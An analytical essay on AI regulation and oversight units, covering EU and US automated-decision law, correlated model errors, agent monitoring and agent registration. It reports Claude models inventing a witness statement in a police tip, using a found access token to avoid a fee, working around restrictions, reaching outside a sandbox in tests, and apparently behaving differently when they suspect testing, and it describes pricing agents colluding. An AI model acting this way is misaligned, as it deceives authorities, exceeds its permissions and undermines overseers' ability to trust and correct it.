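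Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises several of the cases. In one, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

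The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. On 18 July the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

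The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The police system marked the model's false tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic had no control over the spam filter, and a false lead could have wasted investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

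Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Because most of the delay was in detection, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline for reporting known incidents, though nine days is also a long time to leave a false statement in police records.

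A test of dangerous capabilities would have been little use here, because filling in a form takes no unusual skill. The problem arose because the model would invent testimony, the task sent it to random pages, and it had permission to submit what it wrote. If such a task is repeated often enough, the model will eventually reach a page where an invented answer can do harm.

Anthropic responded mainly by changing the conditions of use. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic is therefore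 changing both the deployment and the model, and has acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough.

Internal use can be riskier than public use because employees may have newer models, fewer safeguards and access to more sensitive systems. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment to be more likely in internal use than in external use. Constantin notes that the report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. A rule triggered by public release would not apply to that model unless Anthropic changed its plans.

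Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. But reviewing each new model once would not have been enough to prevent the police tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Haiku 4.5 was already on sale to businesses. The decision to let it submit forms on other people's websites also needed review.

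## Decisions about individual people

A bank may use one AI system to assess thousands of loan applications, but each applicant cares about their own result. Some laws therefore use each decision about a person, such as the refusal of a loan or a job, as their unit. Unlike a model's training compute, this unit identifies who was harmed and who could remedy the harm.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

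Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

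The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The case concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

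The CJEU held that the score could itself be a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank might have to explain the score's logic to the applicant but generally would not know it, and SCHUFA, which would know it, would have no duty to explain. Producing a score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The prohibition holds even if no applicant invokes it.

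Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants who score below some level, and another refuses 40% of them after weighing other evidence. The same score for the same person is probably a decision when sent to the first bank, but may not be when sent to the second. The agency cannot tell which it is from its own software and has to know how its customers behave. The ruling also gives no percentage at which "strongly" begins.

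### Colorado's change of unit

Colorado changed its unit of analysis between two laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, identified by their role in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. That act never took effect. The governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, thirteen days after it was introduced. The new law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

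| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | High-risk AI systems | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Areas of life | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services |
| Employment | Any employment opportunity | Only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |

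Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists the dropped duties and calls the new framework decidedly narrower. Both acts refer to consequential decisions, but the original act used them mainly to identify which systems it covered. A company would then have had to examine each of those systems as a whole for discrimination. Under the new act, the most demanding duties begin when a particular person gets a bad result. The explanation given to that person comes after the harm, whereas an impact assessment might have found a pattern of errors before anyone complained.

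Colorado's new law is broader than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, whether or not the technology infers anything. A bank's old logistic-regression scorecard therefore fits Colorado's definition, though it might fall outside the EU's definition of AI. But the law doesn't apply fully across the seven areas it lists. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the act doesn't apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers.

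### What counts as material influence

An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* factor (one too small to matter legally) and it affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The legislature let the state's attorney general clarify this definition. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings. Under Standard 1, a factor is *de minimis* only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, a factor is *de minimis* if it is not a substantial factor, and it may be *de minimis* if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

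The choice matters most in close cases. Suppose an employer weights an automated score at 20% and the interviewers' average score at 80%, and requires a total of 70. An applicant with 75 from the interviewers and 40 from the software gets 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68 and is rejected. The applicant would have passed on the interviewers' score alone, so the software changed the outcome. Standard 1 would cover this decision, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interviews played a significantly larger role, so the applicant might have no right to an explanation.

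In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) writes that the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports that choice but objects to the draft's presumption of material influence, which applies if an output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the result. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when the reviewer reaches the same answer independently.

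Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If a tool and a reviewer are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The presumption would therefore apply to most decisions even if the tool had no influence. But the employer can rebut it, for example by showing that the reviewer analysed substantial other information and had the authority and knowledge to decide. It seems fair to put this burden on the employer rather than the applicant, because only the employer has the records.

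Nobody can observe how a score influenced a single decision. An employer could measure the score's average influence by hiding it from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers reject 30% of low-scoring applicants without seeing the score and 50% when they see it, the score changes about 20 outcomes per 100 such applicants, but nobody can tell which 20. The legal test applies to each decision, so this kind of evidence cannot settle it in an individual case.

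The rulemaking also has to settle who owes the duties when several companies take part. The Colorado Department of Law's notice asks what should happen when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on its output, and leaves open whether the agency, the employer or both should be responsible. The CJEU faced a similar problem in SCHUFA and dealt with it by treating the credit agency's score as itself a decision.

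### Exclusions and duties

The act does not count advertising, marketing, search, product recommendations, content moderation or activities involving fraud-prevention technology as consequential decisions. Someone who cannot open a bank account because software wrongly flagged them as a fraudster may therefore lack the rights the act gives someone refused credit by a model.

A chatbot that answers consumers' questions is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output for them. A written prohibition is therefore part of the test, unlike in the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems.

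The act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, unless they produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A summary of a rental applicant's references is therefore outside the act, but it may be covered if it concludes that the applicant is "likely to miss payments". A summary can also influence the landlord by omission. If it leaves out the applicant's ten years of on-time rent, it contains no inference that would end the exclusion, and the applicant may never learn why the landlord hesitated.

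For covered decisions, the company must first give notice that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice is enough. If the result is adverse, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then request instructions for correcting inaccurate data and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

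The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example of a tenant charged a larger deposit because software predicted property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the risk score, 82 out of 100, and that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. A reference to "internal standards" would not be specific enough. The tenant could correct a false entry in the rental history but not the risk score itself, because the act exempts scores and predictions from the right to correct. Correcting the entry therefore helps only if the landlord runs the software again or a reviewer takes the new facts into account.

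Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The act appropriated $46,190, based on an estimate that the work would require the equivalent of 0.4 additional employees in the 2026–27 budget year. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and courts are to divide fault between the developer and the deployer in those cases.

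### Human reviewers in California and the EU

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A tool is outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objects that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower and wants the state to tighten it.

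Consider a loan officer who sees a low automated score, reads the application and refuses the loan:

| Rule | Does the officer's review take the case out of scope? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | It can, but the score may itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it |
| EU AI Act | No, because the system's class depends on its purpose |
| Colorado, October draft | The law presumes influence, but the bank can rebut this |
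| California | Yes, if the officer meets all three conditions |

The EU therefore uses both approaches. Having a human make a decision can take it outside the GDPR's rule without changing the system's high-risk status, as the European Commission reads the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from having nobody consider their case, while the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy are useful even when somebody does.

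Unlike the EU's high-risk classification, California's approach has the practical advantage of rewarding a company for employing a competent reviewer. But the reward also gives companies a reason to claim more review than takes place. A recruiter with eight hours to assess 1,000 scored applications has less than 29 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to analyse the score and everything else in the file. A regulator could test a company's claim by inserting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. California's three conditions describe a reviewer's knowledge, conduct and authority, but none sets a success rate.

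When California's rules do apply, they can give people more options than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan notes that businesses must generally offer a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. Colorado's act has no opt-out, but it covers nonprofits and small organisations, while California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or personal data.

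### Finding the decision in a chain of steps

All these laws assume that someone can identify the decision, which can be difficult. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning one that was considered, was likely to alter the outcome and carried more weight than any other factor. If five tools contributed equally to a result, none would qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise the bill because people use general-purpose models for many small steps in their work, and it is often unclear which step is the consequential decision. HB 1709 failed in 2025. Texas instead passed HB 149, which relies mainly on prohibitions, several of which depend on the user's or developer's intent.

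A rental agency might use AI to choose who sees a listing, which enquiries to answer first, whom to invite for a viewing, whose application to process and how to summarise the references. Suppose each step keeps 90% of one group of suitable tenants and 80% of another. After all five steps, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second remain. At each step, the second group's rate is 89% of the first group's, which would pass the four-fifths rule of thumb that US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring. Over all five steps, the ratio is about 55%, which would fail it.

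Colorado's law covers some of this chain. It excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage only where these do not materially influence access, and the draft presumption covers outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees. The exclusion for advertising has no such condition, so the first step, advertising, is outside the act even if it removes many suitable tenants. To measure the harm, an assessor has to follow people from the first step to the last. This would still miss harmful actions that are not decisions about a person, such as an agent emailing a tenant's bank details to a stranger.

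### What error rates per decision hide

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to all ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and so make the same errors, the chance is one in ten.

A regulator who audits any single employer finds that it wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, whether the employers make independent errors or share a model. The average good applicant also receives one wrongful rejection in both cases. If the errors are independent, about 65% of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all of them get an offer somewhere. With the shared model, 90% are never wrongly rejected and the other 10% are rejected everywhere. Even if only half of each employer's wrongful rejections come from a shared fault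 that affects the same people, about one good applicant in twenty is rejected everywhere.

Algorithmic monoculture is widespread reliance on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire from the same pool, using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm. They showed that both firms can choose the algorithm because it is more accurate for each of them alone, yet hire worse people overall than if both had used their own judgement. When the firms share a ranking, the second to hire takes the next name on the list. If it ranks the candidates independently, it may pick out someone whom the first firm underrated. Whether the shared algorithm leads to worse hiring depends on how accurate it is, and a good enough one can still be better for everyone.

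Other work measures how often multiple systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system failed with how often this would happen if failures were independent. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures more concentrated, while sharing an underlying pretrained model had mixed effects. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that improvements in individual systems rarely reduced the number of cases that every system got wrong.

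Employers that buy models from different companies can still reject the same people by mistake, because the models' errors are often correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models on two leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed. The paper covers models from 2025 and earlier, so the figures may have changed. If models become more accurate and their errors more correlated, employers could make fewer mistakes each year while rejecting more of the same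 people.

Human review can make employers' decisions less correlated. If every employer's reviewer independently corrects half of the shared model's wrongful rejections, the chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant falls from one in ten to about one in 10,000. But in Colorado, applicants have to request each review. An applicant who requests only one review still has about a one-in-twenty chance, overall, of being rejected by all ten employers. Review also helps less if all the reviewers read the same misleading summary.

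### Rights that do not depend on aggregate risk

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives reasons for regulators to be cautious about concentrating on totals. Kaminski argues that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice with consequences. Risk regulation works best where regulators can measure harms, so it works less well for injuries such as loss of dignity, which are hard to measure. It can make political choices about who should bear a harm look technical. It also mostly tries to reduce harm in advance, so it usually does little to compensate people who are injured anyway.

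The case for individual rights starts from the people a system wrongly decides against. If a lender's new model cuts wrongful refusals from 5% to 1%, aggregate harm falls by 80%, and the lender was probably right to adopt it. But an applicant whom it refused because of somebody else's debt can still reasonably demand to know the reason and have the record corrected. The strength of that demand does not depend on how many others were refused, so the right to make it should not disappear because the system as a whole passes a risk assessment.

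Rights only work if people have the time to use them and suspect that something went wrong. Someone who never saw an advertisement has nothing to contest. A single explanation also can't show a pattern. But Colorado's law lets an applicant ask for the name, version and developer of the tool, so ten applicants who compared answers might discover that one model had rejected them all.

From 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies it allowed to cure a violation. The state's act does not require companies to report how many covered decisions they made, how many people asked for a review or how often the reviewer reversed the result.

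## Agent actions, runs and groups of agents

Some harms, such as a leak of bank details, involve no decision about a person, so an assessor has to follow what the agent does to count them. The possible units, from smallest to largest, are a single action, a run, one agent instance over time, and a group of interacting agents.

### What each unit makes visible

In the online shop, paying one refund is an action. A run is everything the assistant does about the broken lamp, from the customer's message to the courier booking. The instance is the shop's copy of the assistant, which keeps its memory and its access to the payment account between runs. The group might include the courier's booking agent and a customer's personal shopping agent that negotiates compensation.

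| Unit | What it makes visible | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A payment, email or database change that exceeds the agent's permissions | The shop, the company whose tool the agent uses, and the model provider if the request passes through its servers |
| Run | Whether the steps together did what the customer and the shop wanted | The shop, or whoever operates the scaffold |
| Instance | Gradual changes in behaviour, repeated mistakes and growing access | The shop, if it keeps logs for months |
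| Group | Collusion, feedback loops, and mistakes that pass from one agent to another | Usually nobody, although a marketplace or regulator could combine several companies' records |

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's position under EU law depends on the external actions it performs and the people whose rights it affects, as well as on its field. They sort common agents into nine categories and identify the laws that each category's actions trigger. For example, a coding agent comes under the Cyber Resilience Act if it deploys code to digital products, and a finance agent comes under the EU's investment rules if it gives investment advice. One new permission can therefore change which laws apply to an agent even if its model stays the same.

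An action on its own lacks context. A €30 refund looks the same in the payment records whether the lamp was broken or the assistant misread the message. The full run would show which happened, but few companies can see full runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that when customers build their own agents on Claude, the company receives separate requests that it cannot reliably link into sessions. Anthropic therefore studied 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) one at a time. It could not always tell whether a call was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result later. It can follow whole sessions only in its own products, such as its coding agent Claude Code. The shop can see complete runs, but only from one agent.

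Some changes become visible only over months. Suppose the assistant saves a note whenever it makes an exception to the returns policy, and treats the notes as precedents. It might accept 2% of late returns in January and 20% in June, even though each acceptance looks reasonable compared with the previous one. If an agent like this were high-risk under the AI Act, its provider would have to decide when the change went beyond the adaptation it had planned for and became a "substantial modification". Nannini and colleagues list drawing this boundary as one of the difficulties particular to agents. Replacing the model makes comparisons over time even harder, because the shop may keep the assistant's name, memory and permissions while changing the part that chooses its actions.

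### From a rate per action to a rate per run

Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a run of 500 actions contains at least one wrong action is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

Errors are rarely spread so evenly, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of tasks have an error rate of 1% per action and the rest never fail. The average is still 0.1% per action, but now only about 10% of runs contain an error. Nearly every hard task goes wrong, usually several times, and the easy ones all succeed. More extreme patterns are also possible with the same average:

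| How the wrong actions are spread over 500-action runs | Runs with at least one wrong action |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a run | 50% |
| Independently, at 0.1% per action | 39% |
| Only in a tenth of tasks, at 1% per action | 10% |
| Only in runs where every action is wrong | 0.1% |

A rate per action therefore does not determine the rate per run, which can vary here by a factor of 500. All four patterns produce the same number of wrong actions, one for every two runs on average. If each wrong action does its own damage, as when the assistant emails private data, the expected harm is the same in all four patterns and the action is a good unit. If a single error spoils the whole result, as a bug can in a computer program, the run is a better unit. A company that wants to know both rates has to record the run in which each error occurred.

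Errors can also lead to more errors. If the assistant opens the wrong customer's file at step 3, every later step may be correct in itself and still affect the wrong person. An assessor could count this as one mistake or 498.

Correcting errors during a run reduces this risk. If the assistant, or a person watching it, corrects nine in ten wrong actions before they do harm, and the errors are independent, the share of 500-action runs that end in harm falls from 39% to about 5%. A more capable agent may therefore be safer over a whole run even if it makes as many errors per action as its predecessor, provided that it detects and corrects them.

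Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. At that rate, a 500-action run contains about four irreversible actions. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 0.4% of runs include an irreversible mistake. That is a small part of the 5%, but these mistakes may cause most of the damage because nobody can repair them. The shop could require a person to approve only those four actions, which would take under 1% of the effort of approving all 500. It would first have to work out which kinds of action are irreversible. Anthropic's figure is also an average, and may be far too low for an assistant whose job is to write to customers.

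### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's study also measured supervision in practice. It defined a turn as the time from when Claude Code starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. One run can contain several turns. Turn length is clock time, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures a task by how long a person would need to do it.

| Measure | Unit | Result |
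|---|---|---|
| Time worked before stopping | Turn | Median about 45 seconds; by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 |
| Full automatic approval | Session | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruption by the user | Turn | 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced ones |
| Some human involvement | Tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks; 67% on complex ones |

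Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

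Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but part of it is plausible, since someone who has to approve 500 steps will probably stop reading them. Being able to interrupt an agent is less useful when its actions are irreversible, because a user may notice an email only after the agent has sent it. Most of this evidence also comes from programming, where people can test the result before using it, which a shop cannot do when deciding whether a customer asking for a refund is honest.

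Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The share of agents with a safeguard could be different, because agents that make more calls count for more. If one company's agent makes 500 calls in a single run and another's makes five, the first agent accounts for 99% of the calls. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for supervision are probably lower.

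Claude also scored the tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and the two scores sometimes diverged. Trading cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would have flagged the trading agent rather than the higher-risk laboratory agent.

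These figures end in early 2026, several model generations ago, and exposure has probably grown since. A later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, gives average use as 20 hours a week.

### Rates from test scenarios

Developers often report misbehaviour as the share of test scenarios in which it occurs. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled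 tests, which is about the strongest claim the figures support.

It would be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 oversteps its limits in 3.1% of its real tasks. Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model an opportunity, and most real tasks may offer none. The rate in use depends on how common such opportunities are:

rate per real run = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of real runs that resemble the test scenarios, *a* is the rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* is the rate in all other runs. Suppose that *a* is 3.1% and *b* is zero. If one real run in 100 resembles the scenarios, the model oversteps its limits in 310 runs per million. If only one in 100,000 does, the model oversteps its limits in about one run per three million. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from *q*, and the test estimates *a* but gives no information about *q*.

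The comparison between models is more informative because both faced similar scenarios. Mythos 5.2's violation rate was about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's. But customers may give a better-behaved model more access. If that put Mythos 5.2 in such scenarios thirteen times as often, the number of violations would stay about the same.

Even *a* may differ outside the test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict. In separate Anthropic tests, internal readings suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which makes that comparison, argues that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this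 awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

The complaint is fair, though a rough calculation limits how much misbehaviour the test awareness could have masked. If the same 43% applied to the sandbox scenarios and the model never misbehaved in those cases, its rate in the remaining 57% would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. The calculation fails if the model also recognises tests in ways that the readings miss.

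Records of actual use avoid the problem of *q*, but the rates they give still depend on the unit counted. According to Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 worked around permission limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long run contains many. If every run had 500 completions, the share of runs affected could range from under 0.01%, if all the violations fell in the same few runs, to just under 5%, if no run had more than one.

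The range is even wider for the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts could not have contained such an incident, so including them lowers the rate even though the risk is unchanged. The wider scan was still worthwhile because it found no other case as serious.

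### Harm spread over many steps

Some harms only become visible across several actions. An agent might look up a person's employer, daily timetable, children's school and street in separate searches. Each search is ordinary, but the completed profile could help a stalker. Small financial losses can add up in the same way. If the shop's assistant underpaid five million refunds by 20 cents each, customers would lose €1 million in total, but hardly any of them would lose enough to complain.

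Looking at a whole run helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of step is twice as common in harmful runs as in ordinary ones. One such step raises the probability of harm only to about one in 5,000, too low to justify stopping the agent. After ten such steps the probability is about 9%, and after twenty it is 99%. This assumes that each step is independent evidence. In practice, ordinary runs also repeat steps, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

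If the searches take place in separate sessions, even someone who reads entire runs will miss the pattern. To find it, a company would have to link sessions by the account that started them or by the person they concern. This would require keeping more information about its users for longer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic calls for more research on linking requests into sessions while protecting privacy. Until such methods exist, a company can detect more of the harm only by monitoring its customers more closely.

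### Harm between agents

Agents that behave acceptably alone can do harm together. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, asks whether AI models that set prices and rents will enable large-scale collusion. This could happen without any agreement. Suppose two shops each earn €50 a day when they compete and €80 a day when both keep their prices high. A shop that undercuts the other earns €110 for one day, but then its rival cuts prices too and both earn €50 a day. Over ten days, keeping prices high earns each shop €800, while undercutting on the first day earns €560.

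Two pricing agents could each discover this by trial and error and keep prices high without exchanging a message. Each shop's logs would show an agent following its instruction to maximise profit. Customers would pay more, but only someone who compared both shops' prices over time would notice the pattern. Competition law generally looks for an agreement between companies, and there may not be one in this case.

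Agents can also magnify one another's mistakes. If one shop's agent always prices a lamp 20% above a rival's price, and the rival's agent always prices it 1% below the first shop's, each round raises both prices by about 19%. A €20 lamp would cost more than €600 after twenty rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor whose prices did not change.

A mistake can spread without this kind of feedback. The shop's assistant might wrongly tell the courier's agent that a customer has moved, and the courier's agent might pass the new address to a warehouse as fact. If the parcel then goes missing, the shop, the courier and the warehouse each hold part of the explanation. Nannini and colleagues identify transparency across such chains as another special difficulty with agents.

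Nobody can test every combination of agents in advance. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million, not counting larger groups. Simulating markets with a sample of agents is more practical, but the simulations need realistic numbers of each kind of agent, which raises the same difficulty as *q* in the sandbox tests. Much of the evidence about groups will therefore have to come from actual use, where investigators first need to know which agent did what.

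### Identifiers and registration

A business that deals with an agent may not know who is behind it. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this threatens the courts' ability to hold anyone accountable, because a supplier cannot sue a buyer it cannot identify. The law solved a similar problem for companies by making them register a name and an address where someone will accept legal papers, so a creditor does not need to trace the shareholders.

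Hadfield proposes that agents, too, should have public, durable and traceable identities. If legislators made the user or the model's developer liable for what an agent does, the register would link each agent to that person or company. Hadfield thinks private registers would not be enough, because they can bind only their own members. Anyone doing business with an agent would have a legal duty to check its registration, and the authorities could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law. Revocation would work as an off-switch, since lawful businesses would have to stop dealing with the agent.

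Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in their own names, as companies do. Hadfield notes that such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. The amount would matter, because an owner could assign risky work to an agent with only €1,000 in its account and leave the victims with almost nothing.

The mid-2025 agents that Hadfield described needed constant supervision, and it was uncertain whether more independent ones would be feasible. The case for identifying agents has become stronger since then, because experienced users already let Claude Code work without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions. One of Anthropic's incidents also supports identifying agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip with no name or contact details, and an identifier could have led officers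 to Anthropic without waiting for the company to find the tip itself.

Privacy is a serious objection to a register of agents. Hadfield also wants a register of the most advanced models, but its contents would be confidential because its purpose is to inform the government. A register of agents has to be at least partly public because the people who deal with agents need to use it. A permanent public identifier would let every shop recognise a customer's personal agent, and shops that pooled their records could reconstruct much of that customer's life. One compromise is to treat identifiers like car number plates, which anyone can note but only certain authorities can use to look up the owner. An agent could also show a different number to each business, if the registry could connect the numbers. Victims would then need the registry's help to bring a claim, and the registry would hold information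 that thieves and governments might want.

The cost depends mostly on which unit has to register. Suppose the shop's assistant handles ten million tasks a year and starts five short-lived helper agents for each. At one cent per registration, registering every helper would cost €500,000 a year. Registering only the assistant would cost almost nothing, but nobody could tell from its number which helper sent a particular email. Businesses would also have to pay to check other people's agents, and a small shop would feel that expense more than a large platform.

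Copying is harder to deal with, and the comparison with companies helps less here because nobody can duplicate a company in a few seconds. Suppose a retailer copies one assistant, with its memory, to 200 branches, and the copy in one branch starts leaking data. If all the copies share a registration, revoking it also stops the other 199, which may be working properly or may have the same fault. If each copy has its own registration, the retailer can replace the banned agent with an identical one under a new number. A register could limit this by recording which agent each copy came from and who owns it, so that an authority could suspend one copy, all copies of the same agent or every agent with the same owner.

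Merging agents raises the reverse problem. If the retailer combines the memories of two assistants, one of which has a history of violations, the new agent should not start with a clean record. Company law is more useful here, because a company that absorbs another usually takes on its debts.

Registration also does little about an agent that passes for a person. An agent that uses its owner's login on an ordinary website looks like its owner, and criminals have no reason to register. An identifier doesn't record what an agent did, either. Anthropic cites work by Chan and colleagues (2024) that considers identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring, and the three are much more useful together. The most workable register would probably have the responsible person or company as its main entry. The retailer would register once, issue a number to each copy of its assistant,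 and keep the logs that connect each number to its runs and actions.

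## Companies that develop frontier models

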